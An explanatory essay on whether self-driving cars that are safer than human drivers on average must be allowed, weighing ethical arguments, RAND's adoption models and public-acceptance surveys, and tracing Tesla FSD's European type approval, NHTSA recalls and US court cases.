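Tesla could make a direct comparison in Austin, where both it and Waymo run robotaxis. Waymo has published a human baseline of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles there. At that rate, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, so Tesla's current mileage could already be enough to show a very large advantage, if Tesla released its driverless mileage for each city.

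## If self-driving cars were safer on average, would there be a duty to allow them?

Suppose a regulator knew that Tesla's software has fewer crashes than human drivers, that this holds for the use the company wants approved, and that approval would mean fewer deaths. Under the fourth premise of Tesla's argument, the regulator would then have a duty to approve it. Philosophers, engineers and psychologists have debated this premise for more than a decade, and many accept some version of it, but with conditions that Musk leaves out.

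### Deaths without names

A bystander who can safely pull someone out of a burning car ought to do so. A regulator who could prevent twenty road deaths next year doesn't know who the twenty people are, but their deaths matter no less than an identifiable person's.

Delay isn't neutral either. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but it is harder for a regulator to claim that waiting is only letting die when the cars would be on the road if the state weren't keeping them off it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) reports that Mark Rosekind, who then ran NHTSA, asked a symposium in 2016, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

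Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) point out in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that even a 5% reduction would save hundreds of lives a year in a country like the United States. They regard protecting citizens from death and injury as a central task of the state, so they conclude that a state has a powerful moral reason to promote cars that would do this. They think the same reason supports writing liability law so that lawsuits don't stop manufacturers from improving the cars.

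In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister asked whether licensing automated cars was "ethically justifiable or possibly even imperative", in a passage that the AI Standards Hub reproduces. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission concluded that it is an ethical imperative if the systems cause fewer accidents than human drivers. The commission called this condition a positive balance of risks, which engineers usually shorten to "positive risk balance".

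The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) makes causing less harm than human driving a minimum condition for a licence, and says only that introducing the technology may be a moral requirement. Tesla treats meeting that condition as enough to oblige a state to allow the technology, and most of the objections concern this difference.

The strength of the duty also depends on how many lives are at stake. In Sweden, software that drove 1% of all miles and halved the deaths on those miles would save about one life a year. A regulator who waited six months should be able to justify the delay, for example with a test that could have changed the decision.

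### Ten percent safer now, or nearly perfect later

Kalra, who had worked on RAND's mileage calculation, and her colleague David Groves built a model to estimate how waiting to allow self-driving cars would affect road deaths. As Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, the user chooses how fast self-driving cars spread, how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve and whether older ones can receive the improvements. The user also sets how much people drive and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The model, which is more a calculator than a forecast, then gives the deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars.

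In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves compared three policies across 500 possible futures. The permissive policy allowed sales of self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the stricter policies waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the short term, the permissive policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage of the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. In the long term, it was never worse. According to the report's abstract, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths in some cases. The policies saved similar numbers of lives only if the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

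RAND published two of these futures in detail.

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with people | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Cars reach about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| They drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The calculation used for Tesla's figure of 32,000 lives, which multiplies yearly road deaths by the cars' share of miles and by the reduction in the death rate, gives about the same ratio between early release and waiting as RAND's totals. If road deaths would otherwise stay at 37,000 a year, and the cars' share and safety both rise at a steady rate, early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and waiting saves about 400,000. RAND's totals are higher partly because it assumed that Americans would drive more.

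In this version, early release saves 780,000 lives, but only about 53,000 of them before 2035, while the cars are still improving. The article stresses that cars learn faster when many people use them, but early release would save more lives even without that effect. If developers could make cars 90% safer by 2035 without selling any, and released them then, they would save about 530,000 lives, some 250,000 fewer than with early release. Most of that gap arises because people replace their cars slowly, and early release starts that process fifteen years sooner.

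An early start is valuable only if the cars people bought early can receive the later software. That is doubtful for Tesla, because its Hardware 3 cars can't drive unsupervised. An early car that stays 10% safer until it is scrapped saves few lives, and its owner may put off buying a better one.

A government would also struggle to apply the 10% rule. Kalra herself said there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. Showing a 10% lower death rate would take about 50 billion miles, by the method that gave 12 billion miles for a 20% lower rate. That is roughly three times Tesla's worldwide total in November 2026.

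Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when she did the work. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report, which went through peer review. Readers can also change the inputs rather than rely on her judgement. But none of the inputs covers who buys the cars, who dies in them or how the public reacts.

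### The careful driver

A small share of drivers, many of them young or reckless, cause most road deaths. As Sparrow and Howard (2017) point out in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, a self-driving car could therefore be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. Suppose one driver in ten is reckless and these drivers cause half of all crashes. The careful drivers would then crash at 56% of the average rate. If one of them switched to a car 10% safer than the average driver, their crash risk would rise by 62%.

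This affects total crashes as well as the careful driver. The table shows how crashes would change in this invented population if everyone drove the same distance.

| Who switches to the self-driving car | Car 10% safer than average | Car 50% safer | Car 80% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% fewer crashes | 50% fewer | 80% fewer |
| Only the reckless tenth | 41% fewer | 45% fewer | 48% fewer |
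| Only the careful nine-tenths | 31% more | 5% fewer | 32% fewer |

If careful people bought the 10% safer car and reckless people kept driving, there would be more crashes. A car that is "safer than the average driver" does not guarantee fewer deaths, because its buyers may be better drivers than average. In this example, once the car is more than 44% safer than average, it is safer than the careful drivers too, and crashes fall no matter who switches.

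Sparrow and Howard write that a consequentialist, who judges a policy by its overall results, would introduce the cars as soon as they reduce total deaths. They add that someone closer to Kant, who held that we must never treat people merely as a means, might object to putting careful drivers at greater risk for the benefit of others, and might wait until the cars are safer than most drivers, or even than the best.

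Sparrow and Howard favour the consequentialist answer for public policy. They argue that every transport policy puts someone at risk, and that delaying self-driving cars for the sake of the best drivers would risk many lives to protect a few. They also think a company that can build a car safer than the average driver can probably soon build one safer than the best.

If the government only permits the cars, a careful driver who would be safer driving themselves doesn't have to buy one. This answers the objection only if buyers can find out how safe the car is compared with someone like them, which they can't learn from Tesla's comparison with the US average. Being free not to buy the car also does little for the people outside it. A large enough safety advantage would remove much of the problem, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would be more than large enough in the example.

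### Nine deaths in place of ten

Suppose ten people die on the roads each year in a town of 100,000, and self-driving cars reduce that to nine. Because software makes different mistakes from people, perhaps four of the ten survive, and three people die who would otherwise have lived. The families of those three could truthfully say that the town's decision to allow the cars led to the deaths.

The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin quote, finds this troubling. He imagines that self-driving cars halve the 32,000 American road deaths, saving 20,000 people but contributing to 4,000 new deaths. A liberal state normally can't sacrifice some people to benefit a larger number, so the objection would be very powerful if allowing the cars were such a sacrifice.

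Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that the state should consider each person's risk at the time it decides. Nobody in the town knows beforehand whether they will be among the three or the four. Each resident's chance of dying falls from 10 in 100,000 to 9 in 100,000, so each has reason to prefer the cars, including the three who turn out to be unlucky. We already reason this way about other safety features. A windscreen glued into its frame protects people in most crashes but occasionally delays the rescue of someone who is bleeding to death, and hardly anyone thinks that carmakers sacrifice that person.

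This is a good reply, but it works only if no identifiable group's risk goes up, a condition the two philosophers state openly.

Suppose 20,000 of the townspeople get around mostly on foot or by bicycle. They account for two of the ten deaths before the cars arrive and four of the nine afterwards. The total still falls from ten to nine, but their risk doubles, from 1 to 2 in 10,000, while the risk to everyone else falls by more than a third. They could object before anyone dies that the policy is bad for them, and the lower total wouldn't answer that objection.

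Developers influence how risk is distributed among road users when they decide, for example, how much room a car gives a cyclist if that means moving closer to oncoming traffic. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) examines how such programming choices would systematically affect different groups. A single crash rate can't show these effects. Waymo's breakdown by crash type is reassuring on this point, but Tesla's count of major collisions can miss pedestrian deaths.

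### People who never agreed to the risk

Sparrow and Howard think people arguably have a right to risk their own lives but a much weaker right to impose risks on others who haven't consented. A Tesla owner who turns on FSD also puts at risk people who haven't chosen to trust it, such as a child crossing the street in front of the car.

An obvious difficulty for the objection that people haven't consented to the risks of self-driving cars is that nobody consents to the risks of human drivers either. Every driver puts other people's lives at risk, and governments allow more of this risk than they need to, since they could lower speed limits. Sparrow and Howard suggest that the public resents only risk beyond what ordinary travel requires, citing support for drink-driving laws as their main evidence.

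Once self-driving cars are safer for people outside them, the objection about consent applies instead to the human driver, who now imposes the unnecessary risk. Sparrow and Howard call such a driver "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". So lack of consent can't be a reason to keep a car off the road if it makes the street safer for the people who didn't consent.

It matters who decides whether to allow self-driving cars, because a company can't ask every pedestrian for permission to put them at risk. The nearest substitute is approval from a public authority that answers to those pedestrians and can see the evidence. Musk's 2022 argument rests on Tesla's own belief that its cars are safer, and it leaves out everyone the cars might hit. If a company relies on its data to persuade the public to accept a risk, it has a duty to let the public see that data.

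Hansson, Belin and Lundgren (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that people might step into traffic because they trust self-driving cars to brake. Sparrow and Howard note that this would be hard to prevent, because the only real deterrent would be pedestrians' belief that the cars might hit them. If the cars have to crawl through every busy street as a result, some people will prefer to drive themselves, which would reduce the safety benefit.

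### Faults that could be fixed

A driver who kills someone by running a red light can't escape blame by proving that they have been safer than average for twenty years. Yet a company whose self-driving cars are safer than human drivers on average can be tempted to defend its software this way.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, object that lower overall risk isn't enough. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* treats overall risk as only one of several tests that a car has to pass at the same time. The software must also not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people, and it must meet the industry's safety standards. Their 2024 paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, traces part of the problem to definitions of safety that assume a human supervisor. When there is a driver, engineers can concentrate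 on overall risk and leave matters such as traffic law and common sense to that person, but a driverless car has to handle them itself.

Some failures barely affect the overall safety statistics, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* also lists blocking a fire engine and driving against traffic.

The best reply is that insisting on perfection in every respect again leads to deaths through delay. Suppose that, for the same amount of driving, people would cause 200 deaths a year and the software causes 100, five of them because it fails to recognise stopped trucks in fog. The company needs a month to fix this. Grounding the whole fleet for that month would avoid a fault that kills one person every two or three months, but it would return the driving to people and lead to about eight more deaths.

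That is a sound argument against grounding the fleet, but it doesn't excuse the company for leaving the fault unfixed. The company could keep the cars running while it fixes the software, and switch the system off in fog until the fix is ready. The five deaths are a reason to act at once, however many lives the cars save overall. If the company knew about the fog problem and did nothing, it would be responsible for those deaths even though it had prevented a hundred others.

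Liability law can give manufacturers a reason to fix such faults. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin report the worry that making manufacturers pay for every crash could stop them from developing the cars, and the opposite worry that full protection from lawsuits would remove a reason to make the cars safer. They suggest that partial liability could probably avoid both problems.

### How safe people want the cars to be

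Many people wouldn't use a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three surveys, with 4,566 participants, on how safe such cars would have to be for people to accept them. In the first, Americans used a slider to show how much safer than the average driver a self-driving taxi would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer.

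Part of the reason is that people think very highly of their own driving. The typical participant believed that if everyone drove as they did, 66% of accidents would disappear. This belief could be partly right, because if a reckless minority causes much of the harm, most drivers are safer than average. In the earlier example, crashes would fall by 44% if everyone drove like the careful majority. The second survey avoided this problem by asking people to rank themselves among all drivers. The median participant said they were safer than 76% of drivers, but if people ranked themselves accurately, the median would be 50%.

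In the third survey, Shariff and colleagues told half of the participants that people tend to overrate themselves. These participants then ranked themselves about twelve points lower and accepted less skilled human taxi drivers, but the information had little effect on how skilled they required self-driving cars to be. Across all participants, people wanted a human taxi driver to be better than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car to be better than 79%.

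Surveys in East Asia suggest an even higher standard. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various road risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. Some participants rated these as risks of human-driven cars and the others as risks of self-driving cars. The researchers then calculated how much rarer deaths from self-driving cars had to be for the same share of people to accept them. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea. In both surveys, participants implicitly wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe in terms of deaths, and 2.4 to 4 times as safe in terms of injuries and property damage.

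The same data give a reason not to turn such answers directly into law. Half of the South Korean participants accepted a yearly risk from *human-driven* cars of no more than 1 death in 100,000 people, but the country's real rate was about eight times as high. In China, the real rate was about ninety times the accepted one. By their own standards, participants should have rejected the roads they used every day. People tolerate ordinary driving because they are used to it and need it, so their answers about a new technology partly reflect how new it is.

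Being four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. A government that required the level of safety the public says it wants would therefore be choosing something close to RAND's 75% policy, which led to more deaths in the model than early release did.

Even if the cars are allowed, public opposition could still delay them. After fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles, the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to an American Automobile Association poll that Shariff and colleagues cite. Autonomous Vehicle International notes that Cruise had to stop operating after the dragging incident in San Francisco, even though it claimed a dramatic safety advantage based on its own data. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Groves said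 that if people weren't ready for the first deaths, the technology might "get put on ice for 20 years". That is as long as the delay in RAND's scenario where waiting leads to more deaths. Kalra concluded that the right point to allow the cars is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

Predicted outrage is an awkward reason for a regulator to refuse permission, because it could justify blocking anything unpopular. Shariff and colleagues also acknowledge that surveys about imaginary cars are a weak guide to what people do, and passengers have since ridden many millions of miles in Waymo's cars. Still, the risk of a backlash gives companies a practical reason not to oversell their cars' safety. People react especially badly when something that was supposed to protect them causes harm. In an experiment that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants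 preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing to one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself, although the second was safer overall. A company that advertises its cars as seven times safer risks the same reaction when one of them kills somebody.

### Other ways to save the same lives

Self-driving software is one of several things that could reduce road deaths. RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes an America in 2050 in which ordinary cars brake automatically and warn of vehicles in their blind spots, road design slows traffic where crashes are most dangerous, and better trauma care keeps more injured people alive. Self-driving cars are common too, but they are only part of the plan.

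Lundgren (2024) argues in *A new standard for accident simulations for self-driving vehicles* that governments are choosing between future self-driving cars and future human-driven cars. The comparison should therefore assume that human-driven cars have safety technology that already exists but that most cars still lack. If better braking and slower roads cut deaths from 100 to 70, software that halved the remaining deaths would save 35 lives, rather than the 50 suggested by a comparison with today's cars.

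Tesla can fairly answer that a government can both lower speed limits and approve self-driving cars, and that 35 lives are still worth saving. The objection is stronger when a company asks for subsidies or special roads, because money spent on those can't pay for safer crossings.

Musk says that stopping autonomy means killing people. If withholding a measure that would save lives amounts to killing, then every government that doesn't lower its speed limits is killing people, and so is every carmaker that sells cars capable of twice the legal speed. Hardly anyone accepts this. We think governments may weigh deaths against convenience and freedom, within limits, and are accountable when they get the balance badly wrong. A regulator who blocks a safer car for no good reason deserves serious criticism for getting that balance wrong, but that failure is not homicide.

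### Permitting, selling, using and banning

People often speak of a single duty to embrace self-driving cars, when there are at least four, and they fall on different people.

The duty to permit has the most support. If a state has good evidence that a system will reduce deaths without putting any identifiable group at more risk, and can make the company fix faults, it needs a strong reason to refuse. The state can still set conditions without violating this duty, such as limiting the cars to certain roads or requiring crash data.

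Any duty to sell self-driving cars would fall on the company. Sparrow and Howard argue that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they are less safe than human drivers. Musk makes the converse claim, that a company must deploy the technology once it is safer. This has some merit, because a firm that withheld a life-saving invention out of fear of bad publicity would deserve blame. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt design for free. But Tesla charges for FSD, which keeps the software from drivers who don't pay, just as a ban would. The company can reply that the income pays for development. That is reasonable, but it treats lives saved as one consideration among several, which is what Tesla criticises regulators for doing.

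Whether someone has a duty to *use* the software depends on how well they would drive at that moment. Someone who is too tired to drive well, but will travel anyway, probably ought to let a safer car drive. With a supervised system, the duty would include watching the road, and Sparrow and Howard doubt that ordinary people can do this for long. They cite estimates that a person who has looked away needs at least 2 seconds, and possibly more than 30, to understand what is happening.

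Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept a duty to supervise as long as supervision prevents crashes. But they think that if people typically can't intervene in time, holding a driver responsible for a death the driver had no real chance to prevent becomes a kind of defamation. So when Tesla blames Autopilot crashes on driver misuse, the accusation is fair to a driver who was asleep, but much less fair to one who was watching and had one second to react.

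Banning human driving is the most radical step. In 2015, Musk said that people might one day outlaw driving as too dangerous, though he added that he hoped they wouldn't. Sparrow and Howard think a ban would be right once driverless cars are safer for third parties. They expect lawsuits to push toward a ban, as victims argue that a driver was negligent to take the wheel when the car could have driven itself. Insurance would also cost more for people who insist on driving. Because owners keep their cars for about a decade, Sparrow and Howard think governments will most plausibly start by requiring new cars to drive themselves, with no option for manual driving, and leave the old ones on the road.

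The German commission wanted to balance personal freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others, and it considered a legal obligation to use fully automated transport ethically questionable. Many people in the countryside also depend on driving, so a ban on human driving would be unfair to those whose roads self-driving cars couldn't yet handle.

Being safer than the average driver is a better test for banning human driving than for allowing self-driving cars. Under a ban everyone would switch, so a car 10% safer than average would mean 10% fewer crashes, whereas if switching were optional, the number of crashes would depend on who switched. But a ban would also force the careful nine-tenths of drivers in the example to accept a 62% higher risk of crashing. A government could justify a ban only if the cars were safer than the careful drivers as well.

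## What have regulators and courts required?

Regulators have had to decide whether Tesla may sell FSD and on what terms, while courts have had to decide whether Tesla described its software honestly and who pays when someone dies. Under the laws they apply, these decisions mostly don't depend on whether the software crashes less often than people do.

### Checking afterwards and approving in advance

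In the United States, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no standard covers how well a Level 2 system has to drive. NHTSA investigates later, if crash reports and complaints suggest a defect that creates an unreasonable risk. It usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, moves on to an engineering analysis if the evidence supports one, and can then press the company to recall the cars. A software recall is usually an over-the-air update.

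In the European Union, a company needs type approval before it sells a vehicle or component. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year. Normally the company shows that its product meets a written rule, which for driver assistance is UN Regulation 171. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, FSD, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road, does not fully comply with that regulation.

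Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which exempts new technologies that don't fit the existing rules. The applicant has to explain why the technology can't meet a rule and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as technology that does. FSD therefore has to match the systems the rule allows, rather than human drivers. If cars that comply with Regulation 171 crashed 40% less often than cars people drive unaided, and FSD crashed 30% less often, FSD would be safer than a person but would still fail. If the compliant cars crashed as often as unaided drivers, FSD could pass without being any safer than people.

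Tesla's collision studies compare FSD with manual driving, so they don't directly address the requirement in Article 39. Tesla could come closer by comparing FSD with a hands-on assistance system, either its own or another carmaker's.

European law contains something like the fourth premise of Tesla's argument. Under Article 39, a national authority must grant an EU-wide approval if the applicant proves equivalent safety and the European Commission authorises the approval. The Commission can authorise it only if enough member states vote in favour. Until the Commission decides, the national authority may, but need not, grant a provisional approval. This is valid only in the authority's own country, although other member states may accept it.

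### What the Dutch approved

In a November 2024 letter to RDW, Tesla linked to its safety report and claimed that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", Reuters found. A year later, Tesla named RDW in a post on X about the coming approval and encouraged its drivers to thank the agency. RDW explained that Tesla was due to demonstrate in February 2026 that FSD met the standards. It thanked those who had written and urged people to stop writing.

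According to Popa, the approval of 10 April 2026 followed eighteen months of work, 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe and a check against more than 400 requirements. Dutch drivers have to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before they can switch FSD on. Because 1.6 million kilometres is far too little driving to measure a rate of serious crashes, the approval probably rests mainly on whether the system met the requirements.

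RDW's public explanation fits that reading. The agency says FSD is safer than other driver-assistance systems because it monitors the driver continuously and strictly. That comparison is closer to the one in Article 39 than anything in Tesla's marketing, but RDW gives no figures for it. RDW also says FSD contributes to road safety when people use it correctly, the same condition Musk attached to his claim about Autopilot in 2016. It warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so it would be odd for a European government to rely on American crash rates.

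Outsiders can't check RDW's reasoning because it won't release its test data. Tesla had been asking for secrecy since late 2024, and in April 2025 it wanted RDW to confirm that it would "never" publish documents about FSD, according to emails IT之家 reported on in August 2026. RDW says it made the decision to keep them secret itself, to protect Tesla's trade secrets. Its general manager, Bernd van Nieuwenhoven, had told Reuters in April, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively." Oliver Carsten, who studies transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that the tests and analysis should be public. Regulators in six other countries, including Germany, Denmark and Norway, also refused to release test data.

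In October, Reuters published its findings from hundreds of pages of Tesla's correspondence with regulators. Claims Journal reported that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive and had some success in setting the terms and methods of the testing. The company also balked at a €365,000 bill, according to *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026). Dutch staff often answered with notes about "shared" or "mutual" objectives. Five experts on the regulation of autonomous vehicles read the exchanges and raised concerns about the Dutch agency's impartiality.

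RDW replied that it assesses every manufacturer's systems "objectively and independently", and that contact with manufacturers is routine. Some contact is necessary, because Article 39 puts the burden of proof on the applicant and the two sides have to discuss how to test. The emails Reuters described don't show RDW passing a system that had failed. But other governments are relying on the Dutch review to decide their own votes, and because the file is secret and the emails were friendly, they have little reason for confidence in the review beyond RDW's reputation.

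### Speeding and icy roads

By September, six countries had allowed FSD. Together they have about 42 million people, less than a tenth of the EU's population. By early December, twelve countries had allowed it, including Italy, the largest.

Some regulators gave reasons that have little to do with how well the software drives. A Danish road authority spokesperson said drivers are fully responsible when using FSD, including for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official still had concerns about speeding but said Estonia approved FSD because the driver is ultimately responsible. Holding the driver responsible is a sound way to assign blame after a crash, but it is a poor reason to expect fewer crashes, because a legally responsible driver may still not be watching the road.

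Regulators in Sweden, Finland and Norway were more doubtful. In emails that Reuters obtained, the Swedish investigator Hans Nordin was "quite surprised" that Tesla let FSD speed, and the Finnish official Jukka Juhola asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. The regulators also worried about moose, and about drivers bypassing the features that stop them using a phone. But in the same emails, a Danish regulator thought the cars did very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch one was impressed by how FSD handled the Arc de Triomphe.

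Speeding became the main obstacle to FSD in Europe. FSD's "Speed Offset" setting let European drivers have the car exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. In a letter of 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed this ability. It argued that systems that systematically break the limit undermine both the law and the expected safety benefits, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026).

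A common rule of thumb in traffic research is that fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed. By that rule, traffic moving 50% faster would have about five times as many fatal crashes (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), and traffic moving 10% faster about one and a half times as many (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.5). The real effect of Tesla's setting was surely much smaller, because the rule applies to whole roads rather than single cars and few owners would have chosen the maximum. Tesla could also point out that its European collision counts for April to August still favour FSD, even though they come from cars that were allowed to speed this much. That is a reasonable defence on collisions, but speed matters most for whether people survive a crash, and the European data are too small to support conclusions about deaths.

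Tesla made concessions in the autumn. According to Jakobi, it cut the maximum offset from 50% to 10%, and the setting now returns to zero each time the car starts. Drivers must hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and warnings about inattention come earlier. In Europe, Tesla also replaced the name Full Self-Driving, which Nordin had feared might mislead buyers, with Tesla Assisted Driving.

France had been among the most vocal critics of speeding and driver monitoring in Tesla's assisted-driving system. After Tabarot's refusal in July, the government said in September that it would run its own tests. On 4 December, Tabarot announced that France would vote in favour of EU approval (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). The decision followed road tests (Topalidou, *France to back EU-wide approval of Tesla's assisted-driving system*,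 2026). The French transport ministry has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the rollout and a prompt response to French drivers' feedback.

If FSD works as Tesla hopes, allowing it five months earlier would have prevented roughly seven deaths in France. France has about 3,200 road deaths a year, and this estimate assumes that FSD would have taken over 1% of French driving in July and halved the deaths on those kilometres. The 1% is generous, because fewer than one French car in a hundred is a Tesla. But pressure from France, Germany and others produced a system that speeds less and watches its driver more closely, for every country that allows it. So Musk was right that delay can lead to deaths, but wrong to treat this delay as having no benefit.

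### The European Transport Safety Council's objections

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, objects both to FSD and to how Europe decides whether to allow it. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC warned that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads after a single country's approval. Two months later, it wrote to EU transport ministers about an American crash that, in its view, exposed a gap in European oversight.

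Frank Mütze of ETSC complained that without the Dutch file, people have to trust that RDW did the necessary work. His colleague Dudley Curtis told Reuters that if Tesla wants to make safety claims, it should give its data to a university for a qualified researcher to verify.

The complaint about the committee is partly a complaint about EU law, since the EU handles many technical approvals this way. Curtis's proposal is harder to dismiss. Tesla could share its data with researchers under a confidentiality agreement, so trade secrets are not a good reason to refuse. Sharing the data would also cost Tesla very little compared with the value of a European launch.

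### The vote on 15 December

The decision now rests with the Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a vote. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee did not vote at two earlier meetings and that the Commission moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December, still described a vote on 15 December as only possible.

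EU-wide approval needs votes in favour from at least 55% of the member states, or 15 of the 27, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because only votes in favour count. A country that allows FSD at home won't necessarily vote for it in the committee. Estonia had not decided how to vote when it allowed FSD.

France matters so much because of the population requirement. If Germany, France, Sweden and Finland had all held out, the other 23 states would have represented about 63% of the EU's roughly 450 million people, just short of the threshold. With France in favour, the share rises to about 78%. Even if Spain then joined the remaining three opponents, the rest would still meet the threshold with about 67%.

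Tesla's chances therefore look much better than they did in the summer, but the Commission has not accepted the Dutch approval as it stands. Jakobi describes a letter in which the Commission wrote that everyone involved considers further technical changes necessary to settle the safety concerns. The Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November. If the vote succeeds, Tesla may offer the system throughout the EU and will choose when to activate it and on which cars (Loupia, 2026, *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l'UE*). If the member states reject it, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, along with the national approvals that depend on it. Musk told shareholders on 3 December that he expected to win approval within the month.

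### American investigations and recalls

Tesla has never had to win a vote like this in the United States, but NHTSA has made it change its software. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with FSD because the software could roll through stop signs, drive straight on from turn-only lanes and exceed speed limits. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars, nearly every Tesla on American roads, because Autosteer's controls might not do enough to stop drivers misusing it. That recall came within days of the post in which Tesla called it "morally indefensible" not to make its systems more widely available. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out an update with more alerts.

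NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part, and it called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on how the system could be used. Tesla argues that crashes involving driver misuse shouldn't count against its software, while NHTSA treats foreseeable misuse as part of the risk a product creates. NHTSA's view is more useful for preventing deaths, because Tesla has more control over its warnings than over how its customers behave. The agency also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, since some cars had crashed after receiving the update.

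Two later investigations concern FSD directly. In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another investigation, covering 2.9 million cars, into traffic violations such as running red lights. It began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. EVXL's *Dutch Regulator Denies Tesla's FSD Approval Claim, Tells Fans To Stop Calling* (2025) calls it troubling that Tesla released a driving mode called "Mad Max" around the same time.

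The 58 reports amount to one for every 50,000 cars and would barely change Tesla's average. But NHTSA needs to show that the software has a fault that creates an unreasonable risk, not that FSD is worse than a human driver overall. Running red lights could be such a fault even in a car with an excellent record.

In a June 2026 letter, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had ever independently evaluated the claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer, and whether it had asked Tesla for the data and assumptions behind them. They requested written answers by 6 July. The senators argue that if buyers can't tell whether a safety claim is true, more people will buy and ride in automated cars than if they knew the facts, and crashes may rise as a result. They point out that NHTSA doesn't require companies to submit public safety statistics for peer review or independent checks.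 A company can therefore follow every federal reporting rule and still mislead the public.

NHTSA treats crash reports only as an early warning of defects. That may be a sensible use of a small agency's time, but it leaves no American safety regulator responsible for checking the statistic Tesla's whole argument depends on.

### Deceptive names in California, a death in Florida

California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 an administrative judge ruled that Tesla had engaged in deceptive marketing and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The department gave Tesla time to change its wording, and dropped the proposed suspension in February 2026 after the company did so.

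Crash rates did little to help Tesla in this case because the judge had to decide what a reasonable buyer would think the names meant, and a car with few crashes can still have a misleading name. But FSD's safety record depends on people watching the road, so a name that persuades them to stop watching could make that record worse.

The Florida case concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through the end of a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total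 to the $243 million.

Tesla argued that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrides the cruise control, and that no car of the time could have prevented the crash. It also said the verdict would set back the industry's work on life-saving technology. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed.

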